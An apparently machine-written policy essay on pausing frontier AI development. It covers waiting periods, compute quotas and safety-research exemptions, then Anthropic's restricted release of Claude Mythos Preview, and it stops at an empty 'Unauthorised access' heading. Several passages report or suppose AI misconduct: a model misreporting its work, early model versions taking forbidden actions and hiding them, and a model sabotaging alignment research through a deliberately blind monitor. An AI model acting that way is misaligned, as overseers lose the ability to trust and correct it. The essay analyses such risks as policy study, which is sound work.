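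The waiting period is the limit on self-improvement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's passage on it in full. Amodei notes that companies have for years used models for mundane work, such as making calculations on chips more efficient or writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build its own successor, with no human intervening or understanding the process. Amodei considers this dangerous and wants a principled line somewhere between the two.

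Under the proposal, a company that had trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

The wording bars only uses of the new model that make future models more capable. During the wait, the company could still sell the model, test it, repair software with it and use it for safety research within that limit. It could also continue AI research with its older models and train its next model without using the new one.

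The word "significantly" also creates a loophole, because a company that improved its model in many small steps might never produce one different enough from the last to start the waiting period. Inspectors would also have to judge whether a task improves capabilities, which is not always clear.

Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, presents the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next.

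Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision, unlike the pause the company disclosed around the start of September. The delay freed staff for security and monitoring, and Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It's hard to say how much safer this made the company without knowing how serious the issues were. But it does show that staff who aren't preparing a training run can spend the time on work other than capability research.

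According to The Straits Times, Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. The delay is the closest Anthropic has come to addressing what to do with a model that already exists, because it chose for a while not to make full use of a working model. All these steps were voluntary, and Anthropic can shorten or drop them.

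### The nine-month rule

The AI Futures Project had already suggested a stricter rule, under which a company could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group calls nine months its best guess. It also mentions a more complicated version that would set a maximum capability score instead of a minimum age, and an extreme version that would ban the use of AI in AI research.

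The nine-month rule covers any AI that conducts or assists with AI research, so small improvements are not exempt. Ideally, the group would make exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop them if companies could exploit them too easily.

| Rule | Newest model in capability research | Older models in capability research | Newest model in safety research | Training of new frontier models |
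|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training halt alone | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Amodei's proposed law | Forbidden for 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | Allowed | Allowed if it does not raise capabilities | Allowed |
| Anthropic's trial | Forbidden for 14 days | Allowed | Allowed if it does not help to build successors | Allowed |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Pretraining of the next model put off by at least six weeks |
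| Nine-month rule | Forbidden until nine months after training | Allowed once they are nine months old | Allowed if the rule has exceptions | Allowed |

At present, a developer's own researchers can usually use a new model to work on the next generation before the public gets access to it. One advantage of a long wait is that it would reverse this order, giving customers, outside researchers and governments months to find a model's faults before it influenced its successors. The group also points out that the rule delays the moment when a misaligned model could sabotage research or train the next model to share its aims.

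The rule should also appeal to people who doubt that AI will speed up AI research very much. If they are right, companies lose little by being forbidden to use new models, and if they are wrong, the rule has its greatest effect when progress is fastest.

### How much delay a waiting period buys

Lifland reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research. The estimates assume that the wait takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months.

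A 14-day wait would delay the same two milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively, if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress. All these figures are medians of wide distributions.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model as Lifland to estimate the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The estimated delay is 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. These results fit Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because they come from the same model. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrived, and 126 days is about a third of a year.

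A 60-day wait can cause a delay of 126 days and still count as weak, because the delay adds up over many models and each wait contributes only a small part. Suppose that each new model makes research 25% faster than the one before. During the wait, the company spends 60 days on work that would have taken 48 days with the new model, so the wait delays it by 12 days. Over ten generations of models, the total comes to 120 days.

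A waiting period slows development only a little per generation because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The effect is larger when each new model is a large advance on the last, or when the wait is long enough to set the company back several generations.

Lifland reports an estimate that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, with research continuing, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. It is the closest available estimate of what a halt achieves if internal use continues, and it suggests that the company makes up more than nine tenths of the lost time. However, it applies to a short delay in one kind of training. A long halt that also covered reinforcement learning would leave the company with much less to do.

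The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then seek an international agreement, so an estimate that shows milder measures falling short helps its case. But Lifland also calls waiting periods promising, wants longer ones, and considers Anthropic's trial useful practice. The ranking of the measures seems more trustworthy than the exact number of days, because it follows from how the measures work. A pretraining delay leaves research running at full speed, while a waiting period slows it.

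### An illustrative calculation

The same reasoning can apply to a model that has triggered a halt. The numbers below are illustrative, and only the first is based on any measurement.

Progress banked = speed-up × share of research possible without frontier training × length of halt

Progress is measured in months of work at the company's ordinary pace, with no restrictions and no help from AI. If 60% of research can go ahead without frontier training and the halt lasts 6 months, a speed-up of 2, METR's central estimate, means the company makes 2 × 0.6 × 6 = 7.2 months of progress. Without the model's help, it would make 1 × 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 months.

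So by the end of a six-month halt, the company has made more progress than it would have in six months of unrestricted research without AI. The halt still slows the company, because with the model's help and no halt, it would have made 12 months' worth of progress in that time.

Barnett's lowest estimate was that better algorithms make training three times as compute-efficient each year. If all the progress accumulated during the halt came from better algorithms, 7.2 months of it would make the first run afterward about 1.9 times as effective as the same run before the halt. With 3.6 months of progress, the factor would be about 1.4.

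To compare the rules, we also assume that the company's previous model gives a speed-up of 1.7 and that models at least nine months old give 1.3 on average.

| What the company may use for research during the six months | Average speed-up | Months of progress banked |
|---|---|---|
| The triggering model, from the first day | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| The triggering model after 14 days, its predecessor until then | 1.98 | 7.1 |
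| The triggering model after 60 days, its predecessor until then | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| Only the predecessor and older models | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Only models at least nine months old | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| No AI | 1.0 | 3.6 |

A short waiting period has almost no effect during a halt because it expires before the halt ends. Amodei designed it for a company that keeps training and so has to wait again with each new model. A halted company trains no new models, so it waits once and can then use its best research tool again. A regulator could fix this by starting the waiting period only when the halt ends. The nine-month rule has the same flaw if a halt lasts longer than nine months.

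Even barring the triggering model for the whole halt lowers the total only from 7.2 months to 6.1, as long as the company can fall back on a predecessor that is nearly as good. A developer therefore loses less by sealing a dangerous model than it might fear, which makes sealing easier to ask for. But a regulator who wants to slow research has to restrict the older models too.

The result would change if the triggering model were a large advance over its predecessor. If the predecessor gave a speed-up of only 1.2, barring the new model would cut the total from 7.2 months to 4.3.

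### Whether computing power is the real limit

The main objection to the claim that internal use speeds development is that ideas have to be tested before they are useful, and testing takes computing power. If a model suggests a hundred experiments a day but the company has enough chips to run only ten, using the model during a halt would produce many untested ideas and little progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, develops this into a challenge to METR's finding. The argument uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

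(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

With computing power held fixed, doubling labour speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.46, and doubling progress takes about 3.5 times the labour. If labour and computing power both double, progress doubles too. A company whose researchers have become much faster therefore has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. Once Tadepalli allows for that increase, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration drops from METR's 80% to less than half. Tadepalli adds that the conclusion doesn't depend on this exact formula.

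More computing power for experiments could have caused the acceleration, even though METR is confident that training compute did not. The two are separate budgets, and the one for experiments could have grown faster.

Davidson (2026) answered the general objection in *Updates from METR report*, two weeks before Tadepalli's article. Anthropic's progress has already roughly doubled, and Davidson thinks more labour achieved this without running into a shortage of computing power. If so, the strongest form of the objection, that extra labour makes hardly any difference, is wrong. Davidson accepts that computing power may still become the limit later, and considers this version of the objection more plausible.

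The reply depends on the assumption that labour growth accelerated while compute growth did not. If Tadepalli is right about the extra research computing, it caused part of the doubling, and Davidson's evidence is weaker than it looks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. Outsiders therefore can't settle the dispute. AI seems to have sped up research at Anthropic, but it may not account for the whole doubling.

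The effect of a halt also depends on what the company does with its chips. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If a halt stopped only those runs and the company moved the chips to experiments, it would have about 11% more computing power for testing ideas. By the formula, software progress would speed up by about 5%. A narrow halt would therefore ease the computing shortage that is supposed to hold research back.

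Another limit, according to Davidson, is that some algorithms may show their value only at very large scale, so nobody can discover or confirm them on small models. A company that can't run large training jobs during a halt would miss those improvements, however good its model was at writing code. In the illustrative calculation, this lowers the share of research that can continue.

If the share is 40% and the speed-up is 1.4, the figure METR got when it included other companies' models, the company makes 3.4 months of progress during the six-month halt, compared with 2.4 months without the model. At the other extreme, a speed-up of 2.9 and a share of 60% would give 10.4 months. The objection removes much of the benefit of internal use, but not all of it.

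The dispute matters more for choosing a rule. If computing power is the scarcer input, limiting it works better than limiting which models a company may use, which is why Tadepalli favours restricting the computing power used for research. Under the formula, cutting that computing power to a tenth would reduce progress to about 35% of its former speed, enough to cancel most of a tenfold gain in labour. AI Futures Project similarly proposes reserving minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and for published safety research.

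## The AI Futures Project's allowance for published safety research

Most people who want to limit what a halted company does with its chips would still let it work on safety. A safety-research exemption lets the company keep using the halted model for research on making AI safe. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed an unusually specific version of this idea, a minimum share of computing power for published safety research.

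### Why an exemption is attractive, and how it can swallow the halt

A halted model is the best one for studying whatever caused the halt. Researchers who want to know why GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own work have to examine that model, ideally along with its checkpoints, and they need it again to test whether a repair works. An older model that never had the fault is a poor substitute. The halted model may also be the best research assistant available. It can write the code for an experiment, run it, and read thousands of transcripts for signs of deception, which no human team has time to do.

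The trouble with this allowance is that the same research often makes a model both safer and more capable. Suppose a safety team builds a grader, a model that finds hidden mistakes in another model's code. The grader can monitor a model for sabotage, but its scores can also be used in reinforcement learning to train a better programmer. Similarly, researchers who worried about safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way of getting models to do what people want, and companies then used it to turn text predictors into chatbots they could sell. Regulators can use a test of whether a model can automate AI research as a warning, but engineers can use the same test to find out what the model still can't do. Even fixing GPT-6.1's dishonesty would have given OpenAI a better product.

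A halted company therefore has a strong incentive to call its work safety research, and the label will often be accurate. When OpenAI let safety workloads move first in August, the label only affected how long other work had to wait, but under a strict halt it would determine whether the work could happen at all.

A company that pauses voluntarily can choose which work to stop by team. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause in which a company stops frontier training, and perhaps small-scale capability research, and moves the staff to alignment and product work. Such a pause is easy to start because the teams already exist. A legal rule based on teams would be weak, because a capability researcher who joins the alignment team keeps the same skills and probably some of the same ideas.

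Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that a regulator could count everything an AI company does as capability work, a definition no company could get around by relabelling. They prefer a narrower definition, partly because the broad one leaves no computing power for safety. In doubtful cases, they would rather restrict harmless work than let capability work through. They also regard work that needs very little computing power as negligible. That is reasonable if computing power limits research, but less so if good ideas are scarce, since a halted model can produce an idea with little computing power.

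### Publication in place of a regulator's judgement

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate the two kinds of research, because a company knows far more about its own work than the regulator does and most projects probably mix the two. The group would instead change the company's incentives by requiring it to publish the research it does on its reserved chips. A company that used those chips to look for a better training method would pay for the whole search and then have to give the method to its competitors. An auditor would mainly check that the company had published its work, which is much easier than judging what the work was for.

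The quotas are the second stage of a longer plan. As a stopgap, the government could order a complete pause on improving frontier models, for example by making companies spend all their computing power on outside customers. It could then let some research resume under minimum shares:

- at least 70% of computing power for outside customers
- at least 25% for published safety research, or for donation to independent safety nonprofits
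- the remaining 5%, at most, for capability research, including training, experiments and the AI models that help with them.

This is a severe slowdown rather than a halt. The group would also like to allow safety research during the complete pause, if possible, but expects this to be complicated for the same reason it wants publication.

A company that had to release all its code might keep its production code and newest algorithms out of its safety experiments, making the research less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code with prior approval, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask third-party auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would have the complete records and would make sure that any capability progress still became public.

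This brings back some of the judgement that publication was supposed to replace, because an auditor has to recognise capability progress to enforce the last condition. But the auditor has to do so only for the passages a company wants to hide, not for every project.

Publishing safety research works better for an ordinary model than for a halted one. If the halted model is dangerous because it can hack, research on it may include working attacks. Anyone who wanted to copy its abilities could also train on the published transcripts. Auditors would have to allow many redactions, and each one would make it a little easier to hide capability research.

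Plan A, the AI Futures Project's international plan, has a much wider publication rule than the group's domestic one. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as letting everyone see roughly whatever any AI researcher could see, and run any experiment that any of them could run. The group doesn't recommend this for the United States acting alone, because American companies would be giving away their methods without getting anything similar from China. It limits the domestic rule to safety research, though publishing even that would give foreign developers some help.

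The group thinks an audited alternative is competitive with publication. A company would still have to spend a minimum share on safety research, but it could keep the results private. Auditors would check that the work was about safety and estimate how much the company would gain by building any capability insights into its frontier models. The government would adjust the required share according to that gain. This version would be better for a halted model with dangerous outputs. But it depends on the judgement that the group thinks regulators will find very difficult, and on a forecast of what untested ideas are worth.

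### What the quotas mean for 100,000 chips

A company with 100,000 equally powerful chips would have to use at least 70,000 for customers and 25,000 for published safety research, leaving 5,000 for capability research. In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work speeds up capability progress as much as another 5,000 chips would, a fifth of the number used for safety. That would double effective capability research to 10,000 chips.

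For comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company without limits that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 19% for customers. The formula from the previous section, in which software progress depends on research computing power raised to the power of 0.45, roughly estimates the effect on speed. The last two rows of the table go beyond the group's own assumption.

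| Arrangement | Chips for capability research | Spillover from safety research, in chips | Effective total | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 64,000 | Ignored | 64,000 | 100% |
| Quotas, no spillover | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 32% |
| Quotas, the group's assumed spillover | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 43% |
| Quotas, three equal companies using one another's published findings | 5,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 59% |
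| Quotas, all safety research is really capability research | 5,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 | 71% |

These speeds are probably too high for a company that relies on AI researchers. The formula holds research labour constant, but AI researchers would also need some of the 5,000 chips. The formula may also be unreliable for such a large cut. Still, doubling the effective computing power raises the speed by only about 37%, so a moderate spillover weakens the quotas without making them ineffective.

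Publication stops a company from gaining an advantage over its rivals through safety research, but the row for three companies shows that it doesn't stop the whole industry from advancing. If all three companies' findings are useful and don't overlap, each company benefits from all three spillovers. In practice, findings would overlap and publication should discourage companies from looking for capability gains, so the true figure is likely to be lower.

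The group suggests starting the safety share at about 5% rather than 25%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capability research, and raising it once the rules seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capability progress. But this only works if the customer share starts above 70%. With 70,000 chips for customers and 5,000 for safety, the company could put the other 25,000 into capability research, five times as many as under the full quotas. A customer minimum of 90% would leave only 5,000 for capability research. Even if all the safety work then advanced capabilities instead, the effective total for capability research would be 10,000 chips, the same as the group expects from the full quotas with ordinary spillover.

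A 5% minimum would require little change at a company like Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that safety work used 6% of its research computing, not of all its computing, from 13 to 20 July. If research takes 68% of the total, as in Larsen and Dean's example, safety work takes about 4%, or 4,000 of 100,000 chips. Meeting a 25% minimum would mean expanding it about sixfold. A safety team may not have enough good experiments for that many chips, and a company that has to use them all will be tempted to include mixed projects. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its figures to shift if companies coordinated a slowdown.

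In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models where the extra computing power for safety research should come from. Gan finds that taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. In the model, a policy that takes computing power from customers early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. These figures depend on the assumed rate at which computing power improves safety, so they are not forecasts. More usefully, Gan finds that, among the fixed-share rules tested, a company loses little by committing computing power before anyone knows which safety methods will work, unless the safety research also advances capabilities. A trial at 5% should therefore mainly measure this spillover.

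The 70% for customers could also help train the next model, so the AI Futures Project would keep its bans on buying AI-generated data and on training on records of customers' use. It thinks harsh penalties and interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the bans, but would prefer auditors with the same access as a privileged employee. The bans would also cover any archived outputs of a halted model that came from customers' use.

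The quotas apply to chips rather than to particular models, so by themselves they would let a company sell the halted model on 70,000 chips and use it for capability research on 5,000. To create a safety-research exemption, a government would also have to limit which models may assist research. One option the group suggests, alongside its nine-month rule, is to allow AI safety research only within the published share. The halted model could then help with research only on those 25,000 chips.

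### Counting mixed research as capability research

By November, Larsen and Dean, two members of the AI Futures Project, had moved towards classifying work by whether it improves capabilities and capping the share of computing power that such work can use. They count computing power towards the cap if its use improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year.

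Under this rule a mislabelled project matters less, provided that no large capability gain can come from work outside the cap. But the rule would hold back safety research that also raises capabilities. A company with 100,000 chips would have 15,000 for everything that raises capabilities. It would have to divide them between this kind of safety research and its next model, and would probably favour the model. Safety work that clearly doesn't help capabilities could expand freely, but it may not be the most valuable kind. IFP, which would apply limits only after automated research passed a risk threshold, says the resources could move to a broader range of work, namely new applications of AI, making models safer, or making society more resilient. Research on resilience, such as better defences against epidemics, seems less likely to speed up AI.

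Companies would publish a breakdown of their computing power, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify it. According to Larsen and Dean, the breakdown would describe about 30 projects that the company had classed as non-capability work, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they used. A sample of 30 would usually catch large abuses. If a tenth of the computing power classed as non-capability work actually went on capability research, the sample would miss all of it only about 4% of the time. If the share were a fiftieth, the sample would miss all of it more than half the time. Both figures assume that a reader can recognise capability research from its description, which a company has an interest in making difficult.

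### Whether a halted model should do alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, thinks a halt is most useful if AI does much of this research. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he favours slowing AI down when safety requires it, but doubts that an international halt could last for decades.

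Part of the reason is that algorithms keep improving. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power will catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a halt, and thinks a few years of restraint may be achievable. Human researchers are too few and too slow to solve a hard version of the alignment problem in that time. A halt should therefore allow for automated research, with enough chips and access to models capable of doing it.

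Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who advocate an international ban on advanced AI development, disagree. According to Carlsmith, they think people are not currently intelligent enough to solve alignment, and should first enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the enhanced people. A halt on these terms would not need an exemption. Carlsmith replies that biological enhancement would probably take more than a decade, longer than a halt is likely to last. This is a good objection to relying on enhancement alone, but it doesn't show that automated alignment research will work.

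Lifland also doubts that safety research will move fast enough. The AI Futures Project does not think people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even allowing for companies' plans, which Lifland calls nebulous, to speed up safety research with AI. If that is right, the year that a 15% cap might provide would not be enough, whether or not researchers could use the halted model.

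A more basic problem is that sabotaged alignment research can be hard to detect. A model could build a monitor that misses one kind of attack, then leave that kind out of the tests. Flaws in capability research are easier to spot because a bad training method usually produces a worse model, while a bad safety method may look fine until a model has both the ability and the opportunity to get around it. Developers may therefore trust AI with capability research sooner than with alignment research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* argues that the order in which AI automates different research fields will matter a great deal. If capability research comes first, generally permitting use of the halted model may improve the next model's abilities more than its safety.

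How developers use the model should depend on why it triggered the halt. If it is good at hacking but otherwise behaves well, it may make a reasonable research assistant in an isolated environment, with people repeating its important experiments. If it deceives its developers, they should study it but not rely on its research. For example, the AI Futures Project argues that a company that catches a model trying to make its successor share its aims should take the model out of use until the company has good safeguards. If the trigger was the ability to automate AI research, broadly permitting the model to assist with research would leave the hazard in place.

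An exemption therefore needs two permissions, one to study the halted model and one to use it as an assistant. Permission to study it should require much less justification, because no other model can replace it as the subject and a few isolated runs may be enough. Permission to use it as an assistant is easier to refuse. In the previous section's illustrative calculation, going back to the preceding model reduced the speed-up only from 2.0 to 1.7. If the gap is similar in safety research, an older and better understood model could provide most of the help needed to study the halted one.

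### Exceptions to the pause on gain-of-function research

Governments have tried research exemptions before. In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. Such experiments are a type of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The government also asked scientists already doing this work to stop voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

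Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), lifted the pause in December 2017. He told *The New York Times* that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had made exceptions for 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

The MERS work shows why a strict pause was hard to maintain. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so scientists wanted to adapt the virus to infect them so they could test drugs and vaccines. That makes the virus more harmful to a mammal, which the pause was meant to prevent, but the purpose was to protect people. A halted AI model presents the same difficulty when researchers have to bring out a dangerous ability to test a safeguard against it.

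Exceptions for nearly half the projects don't necessarily mean failure, since 11 projects did not get one. The number of exceptions is also a poor measure of the risk they allowed, because some experiments are far more dangerous than others. NIH had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It dealt with a few dozen projects at most, had a written proposal for each, and could withhold funding. An AI company starts new workloads all the time and pays for them itself.

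Decisions about what the pause covered could matter as much as formal exceptions. In 2016, NIH officials accepted that a project making hybrid bat coronaviruses in Wuhan fell outside it. As a condition, they required the researchers to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. In 2021, NIH told Congress that the organisation in charge, EcoHealth Alliance, had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one hybrid became sicker than those infected with the original. EcoHealth disputed this, and NIH said that the viruses were too distantly related to the one behind Covid-19 to have caused the pandemic. The condition was a good idea because it tied permission to a measurable result, but NIH depended on the researchers to report when they had reached the limit.

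After 2017, a government panel reviewed the riskiest proposals. It approved two projects on making bird flu transmissible between mammals but did not announce the decisions, and the public learned of them from a report in *Science* in February 2019. Confidential audits of an AI company's safety research could likewise leave outsiders unaware of which projects had been approved. This is a reason to publish at least the list of approved projects, even when the results have to stay secret.

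## Claude Mythos Preview and access for selected organisations

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it would not release the model generally. Without human help, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software. It did not halt any training, and it kept using the model itself while developing the next ones. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, that its developer at first withheld from the public entirely.

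No trigger required Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. Anthropic could therefore lift the restriction whenever it judged the time was right.

### Who received access

The access programme was called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million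 output tokens.

The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source software, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and carry out penetration tests, which are simulated attacks. Penetration testing makes the terms hard to enforce, because a partner testing its own network asks the model for much the same things as one attacking somebody else's.

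In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and health care providers. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements first, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access too.

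### Use inside Anthropic

Anthropic's own staff had the model earlier and could do more with it. They could use an early version from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic first held a 24-hour alignment review, something it had never done before, because it was worried by signs during training that the model would be very capable. The review was meant to make sure the model would not damage internal systems.

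Anthropic later found problems in its safety processes that it had missed before internal use began. In rare cases, early versions of the model took actions they clearly should not have taken, and in even rarer cases they seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic still considered the model its best aligned so far. According to a passage quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, an online discussion of the system card, the company came to use the model "quite broadly", often with more access and less human involvement than earlier models had.

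Anthropic wrote in a risk report that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic work. The limit to cybersecurity applied to the partners and did not restrict the use of the model to automate AI research.

It is unclear how much the model contributed at first. Anthropic concluded that it did not cross the company's threshold for speeding up AI development, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. Staff had claimed some large research successes for it in the first weeks, but those claims did not hold up, according to the system card as quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. Anthropic also credited the advances behind Mythos Preview to human researchers, but admitted that it could not publish the best evidence for this. All of this describes the spring, while METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled came in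 October, after months of work with this model and its successors.

### What the partners found and what got fixed

By 22 May, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

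The figures for open-source software are more informative, because Anthropic published what happened at each stage. It used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects.

| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and that serious | 1,094 |
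| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some that Anthropic reported at maintainers' request without checking them first. If the model's unchecked findings were as reliable as the checked ones, it would have found about 3,900 serious flaws in all, and maintainers would have patched about 2% of them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted flaws of every severity and found 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reports, or 6%.

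Some of this was due to timing, as maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to slow down. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. He also rejected the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The evidence on that point mostly favours Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks, and Mozilla's comparison, though not a controlled experiment, showed a tenfold difference. Schneier's complaint about the withheld details is stronger. VulnCheck,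 a security company, questioned whether the flaws were as severe as Claude had rated them, and in Anthropic's own sample more than a third were not. Anthropic gave no similar breakdown for the 10,000 flaws its partners found.

The number of reported flaws kept growing. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that some of the participants verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. One analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen reviewed eight working systems in twelve days, work the firm thought would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. These figures don't show how many of the flaws had been repaired.

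### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find a weakness in HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK's designers intended it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes how the model found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.

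The one researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management. Several copies of the model read the literature, proposed ideas and ran experiments. HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier mathematicians had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. One copy of the model dismissed the idea as infeasible. Another kept working on it and found the symmetry, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges developers.

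For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, and HAWK was not yet in use. The designers could restore its security by doubling the key size, but that would remove much of its appeal. The result is well supported because the attack on the smallest version runs from start to finish and anyone can check that it recovers the key. Leiden University, where some of HAWK's designers work, also acknowledges the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

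The model's second result, on a deliberately weakened form of the widely used cipher AES, was harder to confirm. It made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster, though the full cipher remains safe. The model took a week to find this result, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was right.

If Anthropic had sealed Mythos Preview in April, the weakness in HAWK might have gone unnoticed until computers around the world relied on the scheme. This is a good argument for letting some research with a dangerous model continue. It doesn't show that outside companies need access, because Anthropic did the work itself. The attack also shows how little expertise a user of such a model may need, and why the results need guarding. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies of its findings to the US government and industry partners. Sharing the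 findings early did no harm because nobody used HAWK. If the attack had broken a cipher in daily use, anyone who learned of it early could have read other people's secrets, and Anthropic acknowledged that researchers still had to decide how to handle such a discovery.

### Unauthorised access

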